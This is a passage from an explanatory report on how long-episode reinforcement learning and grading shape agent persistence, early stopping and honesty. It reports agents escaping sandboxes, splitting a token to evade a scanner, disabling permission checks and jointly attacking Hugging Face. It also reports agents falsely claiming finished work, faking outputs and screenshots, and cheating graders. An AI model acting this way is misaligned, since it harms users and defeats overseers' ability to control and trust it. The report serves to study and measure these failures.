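| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 72% | 85% | 1.15 |

A benchmark that only checked whether the agents contained the attacker would give the first three almost perfect scores. Barnes concludes that they took nearly every containment action available. The last column suggests less extreme behavior, since a typical incident included only one or two wrong actions. Barnes's false positive rate, shown under "At least one wrong action", is a share of incidents, not of actions.

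Barnes credits Sonnet with partial calibration, meaning it was somewhat better at matching its actions to the evidence. But when Sonnet acted, it made at least one mistake in about 85% of incidents (0.72 of all incidents divided by the 0.85 in which it acted), close to DeepSeek's 90%. Most of its advantage came from taking no containment action in six of the 40 incidents. However, Sonnet waited about two to three steps longer before its first action, so it may have gathered more evidence.

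These mistakes also differ from OpenAI's cases because the agents were authorized to isolate computers and reset accounts, but chose the wrong ones. The virtual-machine case has both features, since the user had permitted deletion but Sol chose machines outside that permission.

### Side effects that cost the agent nothing

A grader that checks only the target state does not penalize damage elsewhere. Suppose the invoice agent finds a colleague's access key in another project and uses it to download the missing calendar package. The two tests that could not start now run and reveal a second bug, which the agent fixes. Suppose also that 30% of episodes without this step pass, compared with 45% of episodes with it. The grader copies the finished files and runs the tests, so it has no record that the agent used the key.

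If the agent takes the step in 10% of episodes, the average push toward it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.0135, three times the push from the earlier five-point advantage. By the same formula, the signal reaches one standard error after about 107 episodes instead of 940, so even a small training run could reinforce the habit.

This calculation leaves out any damage the step causes. Training would push the agent toward using the key just as strongly if doing so had locked the colleague out or exposed customer records. Using the key gains the user an average of 0.15 finished tasks. If one use in ten also causes damage equivalent to losing two finished tasks, the expected loss is 0.20 tasks, so the user is worse off overall while training makes the step more common.

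Deleting the two unused templates is different because it doesn't affect the tests. The pass rate is the same with or without the deletion, so on average training neither encourages nor discourages it, and whatever tendency the model already had can persist. If the agent deletes a template that the tests need, the episode fails and training discourages the deletion, so the agent learns to protect what the tests cover.

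Even if a grader detects some violations, the agent can still earn more reward by committing them. If the grader gave zero whenever it caught the agent using the key, it would have to catch a third of the episodes with key use to remove the advantage, since two thirds of 0.45 is 0.30.

OpenSec puts an explicit price on wrong actions, but a low one. A correct containment action earns 1, a wrong one costs 0.5, and every step costs 0.1. If *p* is the probability that the agent has chosen the right target, acting is worthwhile when

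$$p-0.5(1-p)-0.1>0$$

This holds whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the reward can favor isolating a computer that is more likely innocent than not. The penalties are also capped in each category. Once the agent reaches a cap, another wrong action loses only the 0.1 deducted for the step, so acting raises the expected reward if *p* is above 0.1. Barnes acknowledges that a model can earn a high reward by trying everything, and did not test other penalties. The four models in the table had not trained on this reward, so it explains their high scores but not why they acted as they did.

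Barnes also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a version of the reward. After training, the model took containment action in 75% of incidents and made at least one wrong move in 70%, so it made a mistake in almost every incident where it intervened. It contained only 47.5% of the correct targets and submitted a report in only 25% of incidents. Barnes treats the experiment as preliminary.

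None of this proves that Sol's training had the same flaw, because OpenAI hasn't published its graders. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence, particularly at its highest reasoning settings, is part of the cause. For Astra, OpenAI says it changed the pretraining data and the grading during reinforcement learning, and that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. Astra's improvement is what one would expect if better grading works, but OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the grading from that of the other changes.

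### Mistakes and unclear instructions

Some apparent violations may be mistakes or fair readings of a vague request. In the virtual-machine case, Sol might have concluded that the user had the numbers wrong. In one of Astra's severity 3 cases, a user asked for emergency changes and told it to deploy them from an unreviewed branch (a separate version of the code). A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception. Because the user had asked for what the safeguard prevented, careful reviewers could disagree about whether the request covered making that exception.

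The results of the confirmation policy partly support this reading. The policy cut Sol's unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and its unauthorized transactions by about four fifths, so many of those failures disappeared once Sol had instructions on when to ask. In another test of dots, OpenAI changed the agent's permissions or the scope of the work partway through a task. The agent adapted correctly in all 17 cases with an explicit change in permission. Four of the 49 episodes were flagged as failures, and all four involved some ambiguity about the limits.

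OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found an even larger effect when it tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

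But a clear prohibition can prevent an action that the agent should have avoided anyway. In some of its attacks, Astra invented false identities to deceive software developers, and a reasonable person wouldn't need a rule against that. In a subset of attempts that were more likely to produce such behavior, Astra always considered the scope of the task in its reasoning, but still often went ahead. It also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently on real systems.

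A developer can separate these explanations by rerunning an episode with one added sentence that states the boundary. If the violation disappears, the original instructions were unclear enough to allow it, but if it continues, unclear instructions can't be the main cause. The direction of the agent's errors is also evidence. Ordinary mistakes should sometimes hinder the task, for example when an agent deletes too few machines or asks for approval it already has. If nearly all of the agent's errors bring the task closer to completion, it probably has a consistent bias. OpenAI describes such a bias in both system cards, reporting that its models tend to treat an action as allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. A grader that checks only the target state would favor that bias, because asking about an unclear permission takes a turn and earns no reward.

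## Measuring persistence and early stopping

When the package server denies the invoice agent access, the agent can try again, look for another route, ask the developer or stop. The number of attempts alone doesn't show whether it chose well, because it may be good work to try ten times to get a failing test to pass but a violation to try even twice to get around a refusal. So a reviewer has to record what blocked the agent as well as what it did next.

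### What to record after an obstacle

The record should start when the agent first has reason to stop or ask. That reason is often a refusal, but it can also be evidence that the task is impossible or already done. After that, the reviewer records the number of attempts the agent makes, the time it spends on them, and whether it asked anyone with the authority to decide. The reviewer also marks whether each attempt repeated the last one, used another method within the agent's permissions, or crossed a limit.

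| Turn | What happens | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | The server refuses to supply the calendar package | Refusal, so counting starts |
| 32 | The agent sends the same request again | Attempt 1, same method |
| 33 | It looks for a copy already on the machine | Attempt 2, new method within its permissions |
| 34–39 | It tries six other addresses for the package | Attempts 3 to 8, past the refusal |
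| 40 | It downloads the package with a colleague's access key | Attempt 9, limit crossed |
| 41 | It reports that all tests pass | Never asked, never mentioned the refusal |

The first two attempts are reasonable, since servers sometimes fail briefly and the developer may already have installed a copy elsewhere. From turn 34 on, the agent should have asked.

If an agent is still trying when its interaction budget runs out after nine attempts, the entry should read "at least nine attempts", because nobody knows how long it would have continued. Treating nine as the final count would make agents with small budgets look less persistent than they are.

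To test whether an agent can tell errors from refusals, a developer can make the same request fail in two ways, with either "connection timed out" or "access denied, contact your administrator". Suppose the agent retries after 90% of the timeouts. If it also retries after 85% of the denials, it hardly distinguishes between the two, whereas a retry rate of 10% after denials would show that it does. An agent that gives up after most timeouts is stopping too early.

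### Recovery from errors

Reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks can make agents better at recovering from errors, according to experiments on small models. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model before and after GRPO training on two tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent has to find its way across a grid. In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees the test results and revises it.

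The researchers put both versions of the model in the same situation, drew 16 possible next actions from each and compared their average quality. For FrozenLake, they could calculate exactly how good each move was. For DeepCoder-MT, they used the share of tests that the submitted program passed. They then repeated the comparison immediately after inserting a mistake.

| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
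|---|---|---|
| Trained model acts better, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model acts better, after a mistake | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Untrained model finishes the task after a mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Trained model finishes the task after a mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training improved the model's actions after mistakes, but not its actions overall. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward per episode rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues also collected 191 partial episodes from a tool-use benchmark, each containing a failed tool call. The trained model corrected the call on its next turn in 41.4% of them, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

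Part of the decline in the quality of single actions may be sensible. An agent with ten chances to submit a program loses little by submitting a rough draft first, and it can use the test results to find what to fix. This explanation fits FrozenLake less well, because each move there was already scored on the assumption that the best possible play would follow.

The inserted mistakes were also artificial. In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the agent further from the goal, and in DeepCoder-MT they had a weaker model damage the code. More importantly for persistence, the agent was supposed to overcome every obstacle in these tasks. The study shows that training can improve recovery from errors, but it doesn't test whether the same habit carries over to refusals.

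### OpenAI's long-running model

An internal OpenAI model did press on past a limit when it spent an hour escaping its sandbox to post benchmark results publicly, against instructions. OpenAI had designed it to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a mathematical conjecture about distances between points. The benchmark's goal was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the internal model had found a significant improvement. OpenAI soon closed the public post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cite it.

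Earlier models gave up at the same point, but this comparison mixes persistence with ability. A model that finds weaknesses easily has more reason to continue and is more likely to succeed before it stops. To separate the two, a developer could count each model's attempts in a sandbox that none of them can escape.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long episodes, and reports that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. So an agent that seems to defy an instruction may sometimes have forgotten it. A developer can check by rerunning the episode with the original instruction repeated just before the obstacle. If the agent now stops, it had probably lost track of the instruction. But forgetting can't explain why the model split up an access token, because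 it wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI also built a monitor that reads the whole episode as it unfolds. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. Users also got better ways to inspect what the agent had done in a long session.

To test these safeguards, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of internal situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new system caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with its permission checks switched off, although it could have left them on. In another, it noticed that a resource was missing, began exploring other machines, and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees. In a third, its commands had stopped responding, so it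 tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on that machine.

The last command timed out and did nothing. If severity depends on the risk the agent took, the timeout shouldn't lower the rating. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its earlier misbehavior in a replay, so a replay without misbehavior is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. The company restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no further serious circumvention.

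### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on July 20, 2026, the same day its investigators linked the company's own agents to an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of hacking challenges, and had meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. The agents got around the isolation, set up a shared message board and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

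At OpenAI's offices, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist examined the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

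Most of the activity came from tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. (The benchmark's own creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way.)

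Many agents kept working long after they could no longer improve their scores. Within hours, they had found a way to cheat that gave the correct answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the grader would also check how they got the answer, so some worked for days to make the cheating look legitimate or to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how agents got their answers.

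The two accounts differ slightly on the motive for the attack. OpenAI says a primary motive was to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn about the grader. The second explanation fits better because most of the agents already had their answers. Either way, a reviewer who started counting only at the first refusal would miss the point at which these agents had nothing left to gain.

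OpenAI's technical report on the incident also shows that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. As in OpenAI's tests of longer sessions, more time gives agents more opportunities, so a rate per hour or per million tokens would better show whether they become less careful as they go on.

Wijk and colleagues found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, although they generally recognized that it was out of scope and unethical. A few refused. One agent hesitated because the target was a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A reviewer shouldn't count this as asking for permission, because the other agent had no authority to give it.

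OpenAI also looked for the origins of this behavior in training. Some training tasks were accidentally impossible. In May, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files, but had no internet access. It spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to break into one of the few services it could reach. In another task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, which the interface didn't allow. It gained unauthorized access, changed the time and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

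This is stronger evidence than most outsiders have, because OpenAI could see both the rewards and the behavior. But it describes a training run with no comparison run in which the workarounds earned no reward. The outside investigators did not examine the training. They had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They caught the model making errors and warn that they probably missed others.

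The agents' instructions and surrounding software also had a large effect. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, agents attacked infrastructure outside the task less than a hundredth as often when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The test changed both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more. A persistence measurement therefore applies to a model in a particular setup, and developers should measure persistence in the setup that people will use.

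### Agents that stop too early

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes agents that stop before finishing the work. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, reproducing a published paper and testing some variations, and told it to work alone and be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning them. He also asked it to convert a program to a different way of handling simultaneous operations. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. All the existing tests still passed, because the code they checked hadn't changed.

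The agent also gave false reasons for stopping. When a second agent reviewed the work and pointed out missing parts, the first agent cited time constraints that didn't exist. If Greenblatt gave it a budget, it treated the budget as a reason to finish early. He then added software that let the agent exit only after it wrote that it had completed a checklist, but it sometimes wrote this without completing the checklist.

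Dividing the project into smaller tasks helped, as did having another agent review the results and turn any missing work into a new task. But with the next model, Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse because the agent spent too long on unproductive checks.

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the agent acts to look successful even at the expense of other goals. He thinks it comes from habits that worked in training, and doubts that the agent is following a deliberate plan. The same tendency could lead an agent to stop early on one task and cheat on another, and he has seen both. He presents the idea as speculation and says some of the failures may come from limited ability. He uses agents in unusual ways, often on very large projects without supervision, and expects these problems to be much rarer when a developer works closely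 with an agent on ordinary software.

In the Fortune article *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) recounts a story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review 80 files. The agent reported that it had finished all 80, but it had opened only 11.

In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu draws on experience training such agents to describe a less obvious form of early stopping. The agent guesses which tests the grader will run, writes a few easy ones of its own and stops as soon as they pass. For instance, it might check only that a function returns an empty list when given an empty list, then write a function that always returns an empty list. Fu distinguishes this from ordinary cheating because the agent doesn't alter the official tests or tamper with the grader,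 so a monitor that looks for tampering would miss it.

To measure early stopping, the reviewer needs to record which parts of the request remain undone, how much of the budget is left, and whether the agent's stated reason for stopping is true. The reviewer can then restart the agent from the point where it stopped and tell it that it has time to continue. If the agent then completes the missing parts, it was able to do them when it stopped.

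### Why a reward can favor either failure

The same simple calculation can account for both persistence and early stopping. Suppose each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 2% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P(n)=1-(1-0.02)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18% after 10 attempts, 51% after 35 and 87% after 100. If success gives a reward of 1 and attempts carry no penalty, an agent that will try up to 100 times gets an average reward of 0.87, while one that gives up after 10 gets 0.18. Training then favors persistence, whether the obstacle is a failing test or a refusal, unless the grader treats them differently.

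Now suppose that each attempt costs something, for example because the reward includes a length penalty. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *c* the cost of an attempt and *v* the average reward for stopping immediately. One more attempt is worthwhile when

$$p+(1-p)v-c>v,\quad\text{or}\quad p(1-v)>c$$

If stopping earns no reward and *p* is 0.02, the break-even length penalty is 0.02. The agent does best to continue until its budget runs out if the penalty is lower, and not to try at all if it is higher. A small change in the penalty could therefore turn a persistent agent into one that gives up.

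Stopping earns more reward if the agent can falsely claim to have finished and the grader accepts the claim. If such claims succeed 80% of the time and carry no penalty when they fail, *v* is 0.8 and the break-even length penalty drops to 0.004 per attempt. A length penalty of 0.01 per attempt would then favor stopping and claiming success, but it would favor persistence if the grader caught every false claim.

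This could explain why the two failures appear on different kinds of tasks. A false claim gets no reward on a hacking challenge that requires a specific answer, so the agent does better to keep working. On a large research project that is hard to check, an agent may get most of the reward for a convincing but incomplete report.

Truncation, which means cutting off an episode when it reaches its limit, can also favor stopping. Suppose attempts are free, but the next one has a chance *h* of running over the limit, in which case the whole episode earns zero. Continuing is then worthwhile only if

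$$(1-h)\left(p+(1-p)v\right)>v$$

With *p* at 0.02 and *v* at 0.2, a truncation risk of about 7% is enough to make stopping the better choice. If *v* is zero, the agent has nothing to lose, so the risk of truncation never makes stopping the better choice. Grading the work as it stands when the budget runs out, as SWE-Master did, removes this incentive to stop early.

If extra attempts carry no penalty, an agent has a reason to continue even when a task is probably impossible. Suppose that 35% of tasks are impossible and each attempt at the others has a 2% chance of success. After 100 failures, there is only about a 20% chance that the task is possible, so the next attempt has about a 0.4% chance of success. An unauthorized method with a 1% chance would then be more promising than another legitimate attempt, and only a penalty for using it or a reward for stopping would offset that advantage.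 OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The arithmetic shows what such rewards would favor, but applying it to commercial agents involves inference. Real attempts are rarely independent, since an agent may learn from each failure or repeat the same mistake. OpenAI has confirmed that some workarounds earned reward in training, but it hasn't published the full reward for either of its persistent models. Greenblatt guesses that a length penalty or truncation may cause early stopping in Anthropic's models. He noticed that Opus 4.5 often finished just before filling its 200,000-token context window, which fits truncation. Opus 4.6 has a 1-million-token window and tended to stop after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, which fits less well. Running the same task with several context limits would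 show whether the stopping point moves with the limit.

Nolan's sources also point to pressure to save computing power. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told her that companies train models to solve problems without using too much computing power. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, blames developers who push too hard for short answers after earlier training favored long ones. These are informed opinions about the industry rather than observations of a training run. The closest to a confirmed case is a decline in Claude Code that users complained about in April 2026. Anthropic attributed it to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. But a developer can make a model more concise by changing its instructions, so this doesn't establish that training was responsible.

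### Training with different budgets

An agent trained with many turns may do badly when it has only a few. Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of turns and counting a task as solved if at least one of eight episodes succeeded. The table shows their results on DeepCoder-MT for a larger, 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Share of the full budget | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
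|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| 75% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Ordinary training raised the success rate by almost 10 points with the full budget but lowered it by more than 11 points with a quarter of the budget. The tasks were still solvable with the smaller budget, since an agent can in principle submit a correct program on its first turn.

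BudgetMix, the proposed remedy, changes only the turn budget during training. For each task, it picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns. All attempts at that task share the limit, and the prompt states how many turns remain. An attempt that runs out of turns without success earns zero. Because the agent sometimes has few chances to correct itself, it has more reason to choose well early on.

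Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training methods, BudgetMix raised the success rate by an average of 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and about 1.3 at the full budget. BudgetMix also prevented the decline in the quality of single actions. The results are encouraging for such a simple change, although all the models tested were small.

However, BudgetMix doesn't teach an agent when to stop. An agent that runs out of turns earns zero whether it reports the obstacle honestly or spends its last turn trying to get around a refusal. The method also tells the agent how much budget remains, which Greenblatt found could give an agent an excuse to stop early. The tasks in the study are checked by programs or against reference answers, so an agent would earn nothing by claiming that unfinished work is complete. On work that is harder to check, a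 tight budget could make a false claim more attractive, because the agent has less time to earn the reward honestly.

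## Testing whether long-episode training is the cause

If training on long episodes causes these behaviors, then when two copies of a model train on the same work with the same grader, the copy trained on longer episodes should later overclaim, fabricate tool use, overreach or persist more often on the same test tasks. Testing this requires varying episode length and measuring these behaviors in both copies. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of the same models with different turn budgets, but they measured how many tasks the models solved, not whether the models made false claims or ignored refusals.

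The claim that training on long episodes causes these behaviors is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. One is that reinforcement learning causes them, which could be true even if episode length made no difference. The other is that agents misbehave more during long tasks, which could happen even in agents that never trained on one.

### More turns, more chances

Even a small risk per turn adds up over a long episode. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of an out-of-scope action on each turn, independent of the other turns. The chance of at least one such action in 200 turns is

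$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 0.18$$

Over 20 turns, the chance of a violation is about 2%. If a company moved an agent from 20-turn tasks to 200-turn tasks, the share of episodes with a violation would therefore rise ninefold, even with no change in the model.

If training on long episodes doubled the chance per turn to 0.2%, the new model would commit a violation in 33% of 200-turn episodes. Someone who compared this with the old model's 2% on 20-turn episodes would greatly overestimate the effect of training, because the old model's rate on 200-turn episodes would be 18%.

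A rate per turn avoids this error. The reviewer counts the turns in each episode up to the first violation, or to the end if there is none, and divides the number of episodes with a violation by the total number of turns counted. If 30 of 400 episodes contain a violation and the counted turns total 30,000, the rate is 0.1%. The reviewer should also calculate the rate separately for early and late turns. If the rate is higher in late turns, something gets worse as the agent goes on, such as its memory of the instructions.

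The calculation suits out-of-scope actions better than overclaiming, because an agent writes only one final message however long it works. But a long task involves more work that the message could omit, so the rate among unfinished episodes is a fairer comparison for overclaiming.

### Other explanations

A model might overclaim because of its pretraining. People who write about their work usually describe what they finished, and a model that imitates such text may describe its work as finished even when it isn't. If so, it should already overclaim before reinforcement learning begins, so researchers need to test it at that point.

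Preference training could have the same effect. Developers show raters two responses and train the model toward the one the raters prefer. A rater who sees only the final messages can't tell which is true, and may choose the more confident one. If this is the cause, false reports should rise immediately after preference training, including in conversations without tools. Testing this requires saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from before and after that stage.

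Agents may also lose track of their instructions, as OpenAI found with its long-running model. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how failures change with task length. They defined length as the fewest actions needed to complete a task, so repeated failures at an easy task don't make it count as long. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. In more than 3,100 episodes with versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, planning errors and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer.

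Some of the failures in the HORIZON study look like the behaviors people attribute to training. One agent filled in a contact form with a made-up name and email address, despite instructions not to invent personal information. Another didn't notice that the system had denied it permission to make a change, and kept issuing commands as if the change had gone through. Poor memory or inattention could explain such cases without any incentive to deceive. However, Wang and colleagues used a model to classify the failures and checked it against human labels on only 40 episodes. They also tested finished models, so their results don't show whether training on long episodes made these failures more or less common.

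Task difficulty is another possible cause, because an agent leaves more work unfinished on hard tasks and has more to gain from a shortcut. Long tasks are usually harder, so a comparison by length alone can't separate the effects of length and difficulty.

The software that runs the model may also affect how often it misleads users. Smyth and colleagues ran seven of their twelve models in the same program, Claude Code, and the share of incomplete reviews that misled the user ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The software can't account for that difference, although it may raise or lower the rate for all seven. The three GPT-5.6 models ran in OpenAI's own program, Codex, and misled the user in 90 to 96% of their incomplete reviews. Because these models differ from the other seven in both model and software, the comparison can't separate the two effects.

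### A test that would separate them

Suppose researchers have many small programming repairs, each taking about ten turns. One copy of a model trains on the repairs one at a time and receives a score after each. Another copy does 20 repairs in each episode of about 200 turns and receives the average of the 20 scores at the end. Both copies start from the same checkpoint, use the same grader and train for the same total number of turns.

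The average matters because an all-or-nothing score would also change how often the agent succeeds. An agent that completes each repair 90% of the time would complete all 20 only 12% of the time, if the repairs are independent.

A third copy could train on separate repairs, with each repair given the average score of its batch of 20. If this copy misbehaves as often as the one trained on long episodes, the shared score is probably the cause, and the long transcript adds little. If it behaves like the copy with individual scores, something about the long episodes themselves is the cause.

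The researchers should also repeat the comparison with a better grader, since long episodes may do harm mainly by making false reports harder to detect. The hypothetical overclaiming rates below show what the results would look like if that is the case.

| Training episodes | Grader reads only files and final message | Grader reads the whole transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12% | 8% |
| Long | 25% | 9% |

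Longer episodes would add 13 percentage points with the weaker grader but only one with the stronger. A study that used only the weaker grader would attribute the whole effect to length, and one that used only the stronger grader would miss the effect.

After training, the researchers would test every checkpoint on the same tasks, with the same software and turn limits. But the checkpoints may differ in ability, and a more capable one would have fewer unfinished episodes to misreport. To control for this, the researchers could give every checkpoint the same transcript of an unfinished episode and ask it to write only the final message. The missing work, difficulty and number of turns would then be identical. This wouldn't show how each checkpoint behaves in its own episodes, so the researchers would also need ordinary test episodes.

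To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in overclaiming from 10% to 15%, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment would need about 680 unfinished test episodes per condition. It would also need several training runs per condition, because identical models trained the same way can end up behaving differently by chance.

None of the studies below compares short and long training episodes while holding everything else fixed. Zhu and colleagues' budget experiments come closest on length.

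### A controlled test with single answers

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ran a controlled test of how rewards affect honesty, although with small models that gave single answers instead of working through long episodes. In one version, the model reads a short Python function and decides whether it is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. The model receives a reward of *b* for answering "correct", which is not checked, and *r* for answering "buggy" with a valid input. It can therefore bluff on a buggy function by answering "correct" and still receive *b*.

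If the model finds a valid input with probability *p*, honesty earns a higher average reward than bluffing when *pr* is greater than *b*. The researchers tested this prediction in seven setups, covering programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They called a run collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest answer on 20% or less of the items where bluffing was possible. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 collapsed.

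They also compared two rewards that had the same average value at the start. One rewarded an honest answer only if a checker confirmed its supporting evidence. The other rewarded honest answers at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. On one set of logic puzzles, with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest at first but recovered to between 68 and 85%. All four runs with random rewards collapsed. With the checker, the model earned more reward as its honest answers improved, so it got better at them before bluffs replaced them.

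The rewards at the start of training therefore can't always predict the outcome, which is a reason to compare several checkpoints. One run per condition also isn't enough, because on harder puzzles, three runs with the same checker and rewards ended with honesty ranging from 20% to 47%.

The model still encoded the right answer when it bluffed. After its honesty fell sharply on the easier puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov could still read that answer from its internal activity, using a simple classifier they had fitted before training.

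The experiment shows that the reward can cause false reports, because only the reward differed. It is less certain that this applies to agents, because the researchers deliberately rewarded an unchecked answer, and an agent has many more ways to succeed or mislead than a model that chooses between two verdicts.

### Agents before and after reinforcement learning

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared agents on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and speeding up code. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the work. In one task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. In a clear case of fabricated tool use, an agent running on DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it only looked for three numbers and a file. The agent then made up the numbers and saved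 an empty file.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited such weaknesses in 13.9% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 0.6%. The models share an architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model and V3 mainly by imitation. The difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it appears in all four groups of tasks.

Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but not a clean test of reinforcement learning, because the two models' entire training after pretraining differed. It's also unclear whether reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat or imitation taught V3 not to. Knowing how often their shared base model cheats would help to answer this.

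Models from other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's cheating rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were also trained with it, and they never cheated on the standard tasks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measured the same models before and after training. The researchers started with two models that had learned different kinds of rules about how to behave. They trained one copy of each with ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and another copy on tasks that rewarded cheating. They then tested all of them on impossible programming problems, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating.

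| Model | Cheating after ordinary coding training | Cheating after rewarded cheating | Lying before training | Lying after ordinary coding training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% | 18.6% | 25.2% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% | 18.2% | 22.7% |

Ordinary coding training even reduced cheating below its original rate on impossible problems built from real software issues. This suggests that cheating depends more on what the training rewards than on reinforcement learning itself. But the rise in lying on a separate honesty test shows that training can make a model less honest without making it cheat more on code. The experiment didn't vary the length of training episodes, so it doesn't show whether longer ones would have had a larger effect.

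### Cheating on long and difficult tasks

METR's first industry-wide risk assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found a good deal of cheating on long tasks. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article that argues for compulsory outside evaluation, models cheated in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its count for long tasks as a minimum.

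METR also collected 44 incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. In one, the agent presented a fake screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished. METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached to complete the work or appear to complete it.

Cheating can account for a larger share of successful runs on hard tasks even if agents cheat no more often on them. Suppose agents cheat successfully in 4% of runs at every level of difficulty. If they succeed honestly in 76% of runs on easier tasks, cheating accounts for 4 of every 80 successes, or 5%. If they succeed honestly in only 21% of runs on the hardest tasks, it accounts for 4 of every 25, or 16%. To learn whether difficulty makes agents cheat more, a reviewer needs the rate of cheating among all runs, counting failed attempts.

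METR discloses that companies in its assessment could withdraw without public notice and redact private information. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor central to its conclusions, so its list of incidents is probably incomplete. More importantly for the causal claim, testing finished models can't show how they would have behaved after training on shorter episodes.

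Thaman's benchmark shows how cheating varied with length in chains of up to seven steps, where each step depends on earlier ones. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, increased moderately up to four, jumped at five and then leveled off. If each step carried the same risk, the rate would have kept climbing.

The jump may depend more on whether the agent can check its own work than on the number of steps. In all four groups of tasks, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against information the agent can't see. An agent can confirm that it has cleaned a data file, for example, but not that its prediction model works on hidden data. With only five chains per length for each model, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

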